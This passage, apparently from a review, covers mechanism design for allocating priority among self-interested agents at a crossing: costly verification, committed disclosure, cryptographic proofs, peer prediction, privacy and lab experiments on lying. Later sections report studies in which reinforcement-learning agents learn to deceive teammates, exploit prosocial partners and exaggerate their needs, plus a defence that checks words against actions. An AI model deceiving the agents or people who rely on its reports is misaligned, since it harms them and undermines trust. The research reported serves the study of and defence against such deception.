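If the manager can check a claim before deciding, it can refuse priority to a liar, but it must choose which claims are worth checking. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this choice in settings such as a government choosing a town for a new hospital, where every town wants the hospital and payments would defeat the purpose. The paper assumes that a check costs the principal (here, the manager) something, costs the agent nothing and always reveals the truth.

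Under the best rule, the principal chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. Each agent's net value is the value it reports minus the cost of checking it. If no other agent's net value is above the threshold, the favoured agent wins without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest net value, which wins if its report is true. Every optimal rule amounts to a rule of this kind or a random choice among several.

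At the crossing, the manager could toss a coin to choose a favoured vehicle, A, which goes first unless the other vehicle, B, claims high need. The manager checks every such claim and lets B go first if it is true. B can't gain by lying, and the manager never has to ask A anything. If both have high need, the total harm is the same whichever one waits, so the expected harm is again 1.36. The manager checks one encounter in five. If each check adds k to the harm, the expected total is 1.36 + 0.2k, which is better than a coin toss alone as long as k is below 7.2.

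Ben-Porath and colleagues also found that an agent is more likely to be favoured if it is expensive to check, because the favoured agent often wins without a check. This saves money when checking costs are fixed, but if owners can influence those costs, they have an incentive to make their vehicles hard to inspect.

### Revealing information only to a committed partner

Even an agent with perfect proof may keep quiet if others could exploit what they learn. If a private operator sells passage through the crossing and a car proves that a delay would cost it 10, the operator has a reason to charge the car nearly 10. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents in this position and finds that in some equilibria they are worse off than if they had no evidence to show.

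*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries close to war over a territory. The second country may have a strong army, which would entitle it to a better offer, and it could prove this by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not on a guess, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. A strong second country therefore refuses inspection. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to have a strong army, it offers too little and they fight.

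The proposed solution is a device that reveals the information only to a partner whose own device commits it to an agreed course of action. Here, the first country would have to commit to make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. If either side submits a different device, the other side reveals nothing and punishes the side that deviated. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. The outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible in the usual sense, because the players act on verified facts instead of reports that could be false.

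Two devices that each wait for the other to disclose first would wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this for programs that can simulate each other. Each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it discloses and cooperates only if its simulation of the other program does. The chain of simulations within simulations therefore eventually ends, and the programs share a source of random numbers so that they end it together. An opponent can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but if ε is 1 per cent, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

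Two delivery vans could use this method to compare schedules. Each would reveal its schedule only to a van whose program yields to the more urgent delivery and can't pass customers' names to its owner. But each van would need to know that the program it inspected is the one controlling the other van, and a program's code might contain the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only the decisions, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

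They acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions yet have the transparency this requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other, so this access doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

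### What technical proofs establish

Engineers have several tools for making messages harder to fake. Each one supports a narrower conclusion than "this vehicle has high need".

| Technique | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key issued the message, and nobody has altered it | The claim in the message |
| Attested sensor | A particular device running known software produced the reading | What the sensor was pointed at or attached to |
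| Zero-knowledge proof | A statement is true of certain data, which stay hidden | The data |
| Cryptographic commitment | The sender fixed a value earlier and has not changed it | The value |

A car can sign a false claim as easily as a true one, so a signature is useful evidence of need only when it comes from someone who knows the facts and has no reason to lie, such as a hospital expecting the patient. The signed message must also name the vehicle and the time, or an owner could reuse last month's confirmation. Even then, a doctor may exaggerate to help a patient, which is one reason some transplant lists rank patients by laboratory values.

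An attested sensor removes the doctor's discretion over what is reported, but the passenger can still influence what the sensor measures. For example, a passenger could raise their pulse by running up the stairs, and a heart monitor would record it accurately.

A car could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a hospital has signed a record with an urgency score above 8, without revealing the diagnosis or the exact score. Honest patients would then give up less privacy, so more of them will be willing to provide evidence. If the hospital wrongly entered a score above 8, however, the proof will still be valid even though the claim about urgency is false.

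*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a two-step commitment scheme in which a sender first locks in a value without revealing it, then reveals it later without being able to change it. Two vehicles could use this scheme to exchange karma bids without a manager, since each would have to choose its bid before seeing the other's.

Vehicle owners may also distrust the manager. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how a designer can commit to a hidden rule and later let participants verify that the designer followed it. A traffic authority could use this to show that it had not favoured its own vehicles, without publishing details that owners could exploit.

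### Comparing reports with each other

Peer prediction can be used when nobody can check a claim directly but several agents have seen the same thing. It rewards each agent according to how its report compares with the others'. Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because all the agents could earn the reward by always giving the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh that awards one point when two agents' reports on the same task agree and deducts one when their reports on two different tasks agree.

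Suppose two cars report on whether stretches of road are icy. On 40 per cent of stretches both see a clear road, on 30 per cent both see ice, and on the rest they disagree. If both report truthfully, their reports match 70 per cent of the time for the same stretch and 50.5 per cent of the time for two unrelated stretches. Each car's average score is the difference, 0.195 points. A car that always reports ice matches the other equally often in both comparisons, so it scores zero on average. A car that reverses its reports while the other is honest scores -0.195 on average.

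The method assumes that agents care only about the points. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers, a motive that their model rules out. A car could have a similar motive, since a false ice warning might clear the road ahead. If each false warning spares a car 0.5 units of harm, always reporting ice spares it 0.275 units per stretch on average, and a point would have to be worth about 1.4 units to outweigh that.

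Such an increase would not help with private need, because the two vehicles' needs at a crossing are independent. Their reports agree no more often within an encounter than across different ones. Every strategy therefore earns zero points on average, and a low-need vehicle still gains 0.5 by lying. Peer prediction can help only if someone else has related information, for example if the hospital is expecting a patient or another car saw the accident.

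Cross-checking also works less well when agents coordinate. Two cars that both reverse every report earn as much as two honest ones. If all cars report ice whenever the air temperature is below zero, they may agree more often than if they looked at the road. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to address this by auditing a random fraction of reports against the truth.

Agents that learn by trial and error may not reach the honest equilibrium. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved that no peer-prediction rule based on a limited number of recent reports makes all no-regret learners honest. These are learners that, in the long run, do about as well as they would have with the best fixed strategy. The proof relies on the fact that two of them could follow a prearranged sequence of reports that ignores what they see. A narrower family of learners, which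 rely on the total reward each strategy has earned, does converge when there are two possible answers and the learners sufficiently favour the strategy that has earned most. However, they may settle on reversing every report instead of telling the truth.

Earlier peer-prediction rules often required the designer to know how agents' observations were related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that learns this from the reports while keeping honesty the best policy with high probability. The total extra cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds raise it about tenfold. But the agents in this model care only about their current reward, and a fleet that planned ahead might accept a loss now to distort what the mechanism learns.

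### Privacy and the choice not to ask

Evidence of need often reveals private information. In *Privacy-Preserving Intersection Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kökciyan, Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a stroke patient who needs to reach hospital quickly but fears losing a job or insurance if others learn of the condition. In their scheme, two vehicles at a junction bid with facts instead of money. A trusted intersection manager scores the facts, and the vehicle with the higher score goes first.

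Their sample scoring table covers four facts: the type of vehicle, the purpose of the journey, the driver's age and the vehicle's age. In one example, a car on a school run scores 0.875 and a taxi scores 0.925 if both reveal all four facts, so the taxi goes first. If each withholds the facts its owner considers too private, the car reveals three and scores 0.675, while the taxi reveals two and scores 0.425. The car then goes first, although nothing about either trip has changed.

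Kökciyan and colleagues also tested a step-by-step version, in which vehicles reveal one fact at a time and drop out when they can't beat the current bid. They simulated 4,563 junction accidents from British records and gave each fact a random privacy value between 0 and 1. When vehicles were willing to reveal any fact valued at up to 0.8, they gave up 69 per cent of their total privacy value by revealing all such facts at once and 58 per cent by revealing them step by step, with the same vehicle winning either way.

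However, the scores are a poor measure of need. Each fact in the sample table adds between 0.2 and 0.25, whatever it is, so a vehicle that reveals more facts always beats one that reveals fewer. An ambulance that withheld one fact would lose to an ordinary car that disclosed all four. Kökciyan and colleagues have the manager calculate the scores because vehicles might inflate them, but a vehicle can also lie about the facts. The manager could look up a vehicle's type and age in a register, but not the purpose of its current journey. Kökciyan and colleagues leave the possibility that vehicles might collude to future research.

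Unravelling also makes it harder to keep a condition private. If most people with an urgent condition prove it, those who prefer not to will wait as though they had no urgent need. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the diagnosis, but it still reveals that someone in the car has an urgent need.

A designer can avoid these problems by not asking for some information. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry presented 20 guidelines for self-driving cars. They prohibit classifying people by personal characteristics when an accident is unavoidable, according to FleetOwner's *The toughest question facing self-driving vehicles* (2017). If a car's software ignores age and health when choosing how to crash, nobody gains by lying about them to influence that choice, and the car doesn't need to collect them.

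The commission was concerned with who gets hurt in a crash, not who waits at a junction. A ban on using personal characteristics at junctions would still allow facts about the trip, such as a hospital's confirmation that a delay would be dangerous. Ignoring need would raise the expected harm at the crossing from 1.36 to 2.8. But if an urgent trip involved only twice the harm of an ordinary one, honest reports would reduce expected harm by only 0.16 per encounter, so asking about need would be worthwhile only if the checks and the loss of privacy together did less harm than that.

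## Experiments and surveys with people

If a car can claim need on its owner's behalf, much depends on what the owner wants from it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people about a starker choice in six online surveys. In most scenarios, a self-driving car had to kill either its own passenger or some pedestrians. The 1,928 participants were US residents who were paid 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the paper with notes.

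In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians. In another, 267 people divided 100 points among different kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy. Legally requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers in such cases might not help, because it could put buyers off. In the last survey, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with one.

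Owners in the two-vehicle example face a similar conflict, since they would all agree to an honesty rule but each could gain if their own car broke it. But Bonnefon and colleagues asked how a car should steer when lives are at stake, not what it should tell other cars when the harm is a delay. Their results make it plausible that owners will want cars that favour them. To find out whether people will lie for an advantage, researchers have to put them in situations where they can gain by lying.

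### How much people reveal when lying pays

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in sessions of 28, 32 and 32 subjects, mostly students in Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by d, an amount both players knew. No two subjects met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

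The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the message or action tracked the number perfectly, and 0 means it was unrelated to the number.

| Conflict of interest, d | Correlation of number and message: predicted | Actual | Correlation of number and action: predicted | Actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
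| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, people communicated less when their interests diverged more. But except at the lowest level of conflict, their messages revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. At d = 4, theory predicts pure babbling, but the messages were informative. When a sender reported 5, the true number was 5 in 29 per cent of cases and 1 in 44 per cent, and it averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew this would have chosen 3.

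Receivers did not benefit from this extra honesty, because they trusted the messages too much. At d = 4 they would have averaged about 72 points by ignoring every message and choosing 5, but they earned 66. Senders earned 37 points instead of the predicted 29. Receivers earned less than the equilibrium prediction at every level of conflict, although the shortfall at d = 1.2 was small enough to be due to chance. In theory, a trusting listener can do better than a wary one when the speaker's bias is small.

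Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. They could sort about three-quarters of their subjects into simple types. For example, some senders told the truth, while others named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed the message, and others subtracted d from it.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that across 25 years of similar experiments, senders tend to overstate the true number. They don't do so in a strategically stable way, so receivers can still infer something from the message.

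People may be less forthcoming when the game is easier to understand or when senders compete. In *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016), Taiwanese subjects played one version with five possible numbers and a simpler one with three. They revealed more than equilibrium predicts in the five-number version, but came closer to equilibrium in the three-number version. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) had two senders with private preferences send messages to the same receiver. Exaggeration increased over time and communication broke down. Two vehicles reporting to one intersection manager are in a similar position, although they compete for a single place, whereas Minozzi and Woon's senders tried to influence a choice along a scale.

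### Private costs and shared tasks

Agents can also use private information to get out of work. Suppose two of three rescue drones must lift some debris, and each knows only its own battery level. All three want the debris moved, but a drone with plenty of charge could claim to be running low so that the other two do the lifting.

*How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) studied this problem with groups of three people. Each person privately knew what contributing would cost them, and everyone benefited if at least two contributed. Before deciding, group members communicated in one of three ways: by sending one of two messages, by sending a number from a larger set, or by chatting freely in text. Only free chat significantly improved the results. Groups that used it did about as well as self-interested people can by communicating,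 according to mechanism design theory.

A larger set of numbers did not help, although it lets people describe their costs more precisely. Chat also lets a group settle who will contribute, which may explain the difference. If two members agree to contribute and the third does not, each of the two knows that the task will fail without them, so each has a reason to keep the promise. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991), which reports an earlier experiment with the same threshold, allowed only two messages and kept players' endowments private. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent, and the results were mixed.

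In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) counted how often people lied about private hints in a group game. In each of ten rounds, the three members of a group could each keep a token or put it into a shared account. Each token in the account gave every member either 1.1 tokens or nothing, depending on the round. Each member saw a private hint about which kind of round it was, correct 80 per cent of the time, and then told the others "High" or "Low". Someone with a low hint could gain by saying "High", because the others would be more likely to contribute.

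The 96 subjects who could send messages told the truth in 98 per cent of messages after a high hint, when they had no reason to lie, and in 89 per cent after a low one. If low-need vehicles at the crossing lied in only 11 per cent of encounters, the expected harm would be 1.52, compared with 1.36 if everyone were honest and 2.8 if everyone exaggerated.

This honesty depended on how much subjects could gain by lying. In the main version, a lie increased the liar's expected payoff by about 14 per cent of a token. Cox and Stoddard raised the gain to 26 per cent for 72 other subjects and 28 per cent for another 78. Both groups lied significantly more often, and communication improved their decisions less. Suspicion also reduced contributions. In the main version, some members said "High" and then kept their token, even though the others' messages had not both been "Low". After seeing someone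 do this, other members were much less likely to contribute when most of their information was favourable.

Subjects were only slightly less honest in larger groups in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, De Geest and colleagues, 2026). Of the 189 subjects, 126 could send messages, and each of those 126 played in groups of 3, 7 and 21. After a low hint, 79 per cent of messages were truthful in groups of 3 and 75 per cent in the larger groups. The expected gain from lying was smallest in groups of 21, because a single message rarely changes a majority there, but subjects did not lie less in those groups.

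Communication nevertheless helped larger groups more. Some members received a hint that wrongly suggested contributing was not worthwhile. In groups of 21, these members contributed 68 per cent of the time with communication and 23 per cent without it. In groups of 3, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent. Many honest reports can outweigh a few false ones if everyone has information about the same fact. At the crossing, nobody else has information about a vehicle's need, so no other reports can outweigh a false one.

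### Silence, evidence and payment for agreement

Evidence works best if listeners treat silence as a sign of low need. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do this in a two-person laboratory game. Senders could disclose or withhold a fact but could not misstate it. They disclosed favourable facts and tended to withhold less favourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence.

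Even so, people communicate better when they cannot falsify their messages. In an experiment by Frechette (2017), senders were more informative and receivers more responsive when messages were verifiable than when they were not. Subjects conveyed more than theory predicted with verifiable messages and less with unverifiable ones. The result for unverifiable messages seems to contradict Cai and Wang's, but Frechette also gave senders some power to commit to how they would report, which in theory makes unverifiable messages more informative.

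*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which Xi Alice Gao and colleagues gave some participants peer-prediction payments and others a flat reward. Participants with the flat reward told the truth more often, possibly because honesty is not the only equilibrium under peer-prediction payments.

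Participants only had to repeat a signal they had just received, so the payments did not need to motivate any effort. The experimenters also explained the payoffs without mentioning that honest reporting was an equilibrium, although a real survey organiser would have good reason to mention it. The result suggests that such payments can do harm when people would have been honest anyway, but it provides little evidence about agents that would lie without the payments.

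### Karma with 400 people

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of karma with people. The researchers recruited 400 participants on Mechanical Turk and divided them into 20 groups of 20. Each participant started with 9 karma points and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired people at random, told each person their own urgency and gave them ten seconds to bid. The winner added their urgency to their score, and the whole group shared the karma paid. Participants could expect a bonus of about $1 for playing randomly and $10 for playing well.

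The experiment had four versions, which combined two urgency settings with two bidding rules, and five groups played each version. Urgency was 5 in half of the rounds under one setting and 9 in a quarter of them under the other. It was 1 in the remaining rounds, so the average was 3 under both settings. One bidding rule let participants bid any whole number up to their balance, and the other let them bid only nothing or half their balance.

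Elokda and colleagues compared each group's total score with the average score random allocation would have produced, given the urgency its members experienced. The largest possible gains in the table are the average gains from always serving the more urgent person.

| High urgency | Bids allowed | Average gain over random allocation | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
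| 5, in half of rounds | Nothing or half the balance | 5.1% | 33% | 15% |
| 5, in half of rounds | Any whole number | 5.4% | 33% | 16% |
| 9, in a quarter of rounds | Nothing or half the balance | 10.7% | 50% | 21% |
| 9, in a quarter of rounds | Any whole number | 8.3% | 50% | 17% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups gained, but all fell far short of the equilibrium prediction of over 99 per cent of full efficiency. The choice of bidding rule made no significant difference overall. There was weak evidence that karma helped more when urgent rounds were rare and severe, perhaps because people could then decide more easily when to bid.

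To see who benefited, Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Every tenth did better with karma except the bottom one, which did worse largely because it included most of the 23 people who had stopped playing, for whom the computer bid zero. Without these dropouts, the bottom tenth did about as well as under random allocation.

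The main mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. The median bid was 3 points in low-urgency rounds and 4 in high-urgency ones, so bids gave only a weak indication of need. The least successful tenth of participants bid about the same amount in both. People whose bids were, on average, within about one point of the equilibrium got nearly the full benefit, and most people who deviated by up to three or four points still did better than they would have under random allocation.

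Training seems to help. In the version with frequent urgent rounds and free choice of bids, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the online participants. Elokda and colleagues suggest that in future a person could decide whether to bid and let software choose the amount.

Random allocation may be too weak a baseline. The experimenters chose it partly because, in theory, asking people how urgent their need is would do no better. But Cai and Wang's subjects, and Cox and Stoddard's, often told the truth even when lying was profitable. With two levels of urgency and a coin toss for ties, the share of the possible gain that plain reports achieve would equal the share of low-urgency players who are honest. If just over a fifth of those players told the truth, plain reports would do as well as the best version of karma did.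 Honesty might fade over 50 rounds in which lying was profitable and carried no penalty, but the experiment had no group that made plain reports, so it can't settle the matter.

Quotas also look competitive with karma. Elokda and colleagues simulated a quota with about half or twice the right number of claims, and it still achieved about half of the possible gain. Their simulated players were as truthful as the quota allowed, which real people might not be. But they also cite an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm, who gave subjects 20 claims to use over 40 periods, with high and low urgency equally likely, and found nearly optimal results. Unlike a quota, karma doesn't require anyone to know in advance how often urgent rounds occur.

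Participants knew when the game would end and leftover karma would become worthless, but they gained about as much in the second half as in the first. Everyone faced the same pattern of urgency, and nobody could rejoin under a new name. So the results don't show how people with persistently high need would fare under karma, or how well it would work if people used false identities.

### Why people tell the truth, and whether software would

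Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two explanations for why people reveal more than equilibrium predicts: they may prefer to be honest, or they may not think through the best lie. Hsieh and Wang's subjects came closer to equilibrium when the game was simpler, which suggests limited reasoning plays a part. Cox and Stoddard describe a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy that points to a dislike of lying. His subjects were less willing to gain at another person's expense by lying than by openly choosing the selfish option. They lied more when they had more to gain or the other person had less to lose. In a later experiment, Gneezy and colleagues found that some people always told the truth, some always lied, and some lied only when it paid well.

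Unless its design or training makes it honest, a software agent has no dislike of lying, and it may be better than a student at working out which lie would benefit it. The honesty in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how self-interested software would report its needs. Under karma, that skill could be an advantage, because agents that bid as well as the game theory students would achieve much more than the online participants did.

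People may also be less honest when they set a policy in advance than when they answer in the moment. Cox and Stoddard ran an additional version of their experiment in which subjects chose a message for each possible hint before they knew which one they would get. These subjects were substantially less truthful. An owner who configures a car's reports also chooses in advance, possibly months before the car sends them. The owner also never has to lie in person, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

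The stakes were also small. In Cox and Stoddard's main version, a lie was worth about ten cents on average, and raising that to about twenty made people lie more. A car that exaggerates at every crossing could save its owner far more over a year. Gneezy's results suggest that people would be less likely to lie if they knew it would delay someone on the way to hospital. But a driver at the crossing can't see who is in the other car, and four times out of five that person is on an ordinary trip.

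## Simulations of agents trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring it more reward. It can therefore learn to send false messages simply because they bring more reward. Economists usually ask when a listener should believe a message. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning researchers treat the communication channel as another component to train and ask whether a useful code will emerge.

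### Negotiators that made no use of talk

An early experiment seemed to confirm the theory's pessimistic predictions. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued each kind of item at between 0 and 10 points and could not see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

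In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding on the proposer if the other agent accepted. In others they could send strings of symbols with no agreed meaning, which were cheap talk because they were not binding. Self-interested agents earned only their own points, while "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the average joint score as a share of the highest possible.

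| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Symbols did not help the self-interested pairs. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took all the items. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate program to guess the agents' hidden values from the messages. For self-interested pairs, it guessed the second agent's values correctly 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without messages. For prosocial pairs, it was correct 81 per cent of the time. The first agent's values stayed hidden even in prosocial pairs, because the second agent disclosed its values and the first worked out the best division of the items.

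Self-interested agents also learned to exploit prosocial ones. Cao and colleagues trained one self-interested agent with ten partners, only one of them prosocial. Against the prosocial partner, the agent got 81 per cent of its highest possible score when partners were anonymous and 96 per cent when they were identified, in games where it moved first and exchanged only proposals. The researchers suspected that self-interested agents might learn to communicate honestly if they remembered earlier games and could punish liars, but did not test this.

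Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, later showed that self-interested agents can learn to communicate when their interests partly overlap. They varied how far the interests of a sender and a receiver conflicted, and the two communicated more when their interests overlapped more. They also returned to the negotiation game, where communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. A slight change to the game allowed competing agents to communicate successfully. The lack of communication in 2018 was therefore due partly to the rules of that game, as well as to self-interest.

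### One self-interested agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a self-interested agent would do among agents that already trusted each other's messages. They used three tasks on simulated grids:

- Coverage: six agents explore a map full of obstacles, and an agent earns a point for each cell it enters that nobody has visited before.
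- Split coverage: six agents start in the left half of a map, and only cells in the right half earn points. A single gap connects the halves.
- Path planning: sixteen agents head for assigned places in a warehouse where two agents can't occupy the same cell. An agent earns a point for each time step it spends at its goal.

Each agent saw only its surroundings and exchanged strings of numbers with others in range. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. They then replaced one agent with another that maximised only its own reward, and trained it while the others' behaviour stayed fixed. Finally, they resumed training the rest of the team with the new agent present. The table shows the average score per agent.

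| Task | Original team without messages | Original team with messages | Newcomer silent: team / newcomer | Newcomer sends messages: team / newcomer | After the team retrains: team / newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 63 | 67 | 59 / 46 | 46 / 104 | 61 / 33 |
| Split coverage | 39 | 53 | 48 / 28 | 35 / 91 | 51 / 10 |
| Path planning | 22 | 29 | 28 / 18 | 9 / 38 | 27 / 6 |

The newcomer's score more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. To find out what the messages meant to the team, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on cooperative agents' messages until it could reconstruct what the sender had seen. The decoder showed that cooperative agents' messages were true, while the newcomer's misrepresented which cells it had covered or, in the warehouse, where it was going.

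A private reward and competition with the team for cells or space were enough to lead the newcomer to deceive, though nobody had instructed it to do so or rewarded it for harming the team. When Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition by putting the newcomer and the team in separate halves of a divided map, the newcomer's messages made no difference to anyone's score.

In the warehouse, the newcomer scored about 9 points more than a member of the original team had, while each of the other fifteen agents lost about 20. The combined score of all sixteen fell by 63 per cent. In the coverage task, the combined score fell by 18 per cent. At the crossing, too, a lone exaggerator gains less than its honest counterpart loses.

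The newcomer had advantages that a car on the road would lack. Its training procedure calculated how each small change in its messages would alter the other agents' actions, whereas Cao and colleagues' negotiators learned from the points they earned. In the coverage task, it also practised for 40 million time steps with agents that could not adapt. A manufacturer could approximate these conditions by training its cars against a copy of a rival's software.

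Retraining the team restored most of its performance and left the newcomer worse off than if it had stayed silent. But each side gained its advantage while the other was not learning, so the newcomer had no chance to find new lies in response. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both learn at once to future work.

In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) proposed a defence that needs no further training, since a team can't retrain in the middle of a rescue. Each agent works out what it would do in the situation that the sender describes. If the sender's next move would make little sense in that situation, the agent trusts the sender less and becomes more likely to disregard its messages.

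They tested the defence, which compares agents' words with their actions, on the coverage task with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. At first it did about as well as a filter that rejects unusual-looking messages. After the team of agents had retrained and its messages had changed, the filter stopped working but the defence still worked. However, it distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the dishonest one. It also requires agents to send their observations in readable form and to know how a cooperative agent would value each move, and it assumes that a third party can verify where each agent is.

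This defence catches lies that don't fit the liar's later behaviour, such as when an agent claims to have covered the north of a map but then goes north to collect points. But a low-need car that claims an emergency then drives across the junction just as a car with a patient would, so only its destination could expose the lie.

### Learning in the cheap-talk model

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, put a learning agent into Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. In terms of the charging station, the drone learns by trial and error, and the coordinator always responds as well as it can. Need takes one of 21 evenly spaced levels: 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The drone uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of need and message. Each round works as follows:

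1. The drone observes its need and usually sends the message with the highest estimate for that need. Sometimes it tries another at random.
2. The coordinator knows how the drone currently chooses its messages, including how often it experiments. It sets priority equal to the average need behind the message it has received.
3. The drone observes its payoff and moves the estimate for that combination 5 per cent of the way towards it.

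The coordinator makes the best choice in each round but doesn't try to teach the drone anything. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform that advises many users, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone.

If the drone and the coordinator want the same thing, the drone learns to communicate even when its first messages are random. Suppose that by chance it sends one message slightly more often when its need is 0.2. The coordinator then responds to that message with a slightly lower priority, which suits a drone with a need of 0.2 but not one with a need of 0.9. As the estimates shift, the drone uses the message more selectively, so the message tells the coordinator more about the drone's need.

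Calvano and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome the two agents obtain at least 98 per cent of the possible surplus, which is the gain from full honesty over ignoring all messages. Their conditions imply that the worst stable outcome identifies the three middle levels of need exactly and groups the levels on each side into sets of two, three and four. The guaranteed share rises towards 100 per cent as the number of levels grows. In 1,000 simulations that started from noise, the agents obtained between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent.

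No run reached 100 per cent, even when it started from complete honesty, because the drone experiments by occasionally sending random messages. Since a message of "0.90" is sometimes random, the coordinator learns to respond with slightly less than 0.90. A drone whose need is 0.90 then does better by reporting 0.95, and the reports of drones with the highest needs begin to merge. Exaggeration can therefore arise without any conflict of interest. When the randomness faded very slowly, the drone nearly always learned to be fully honest.

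The outcome differs if the drone wants more priority than its need warrants. Calvano and colleagues proved that when this bias exceeds half the gap between levels, which is 0.025 here, learning never settles into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the drone's language never stopped changing.

The drone learns to add its bias to its reports, the coordinator learns to subtract it, and the drone then reports still higher numbers. This escalation rules out precise messages in the static model, but in the simulation it continues, and the same reported number comes to indicate a lower true value. Little information is lost, because the coordinator always knows how much to subtract.

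Drones cannot inflate their reports beyond the highest message, so those with the greatest needs all send it. Drones eventually abandon the lowest message, which then appears only in random experiments, so the coordinator comes to associate it with average need. Drones with middling needs discover this and start sending it, and the cycle repeats. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

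This changing language conveys more than any fixed one could. In an equilibrium with a bias of 0.1, the drone can convey only whether its need is low or high. In the simulations at both biases, the drone and the coordinator did better on average than in the best equilibrium. The drone gains from each new exaggeration only until the coordinator adjusts how it interprets the drone's messages. Because the drone learns slowly, the interpretation it exploits is always about to change.

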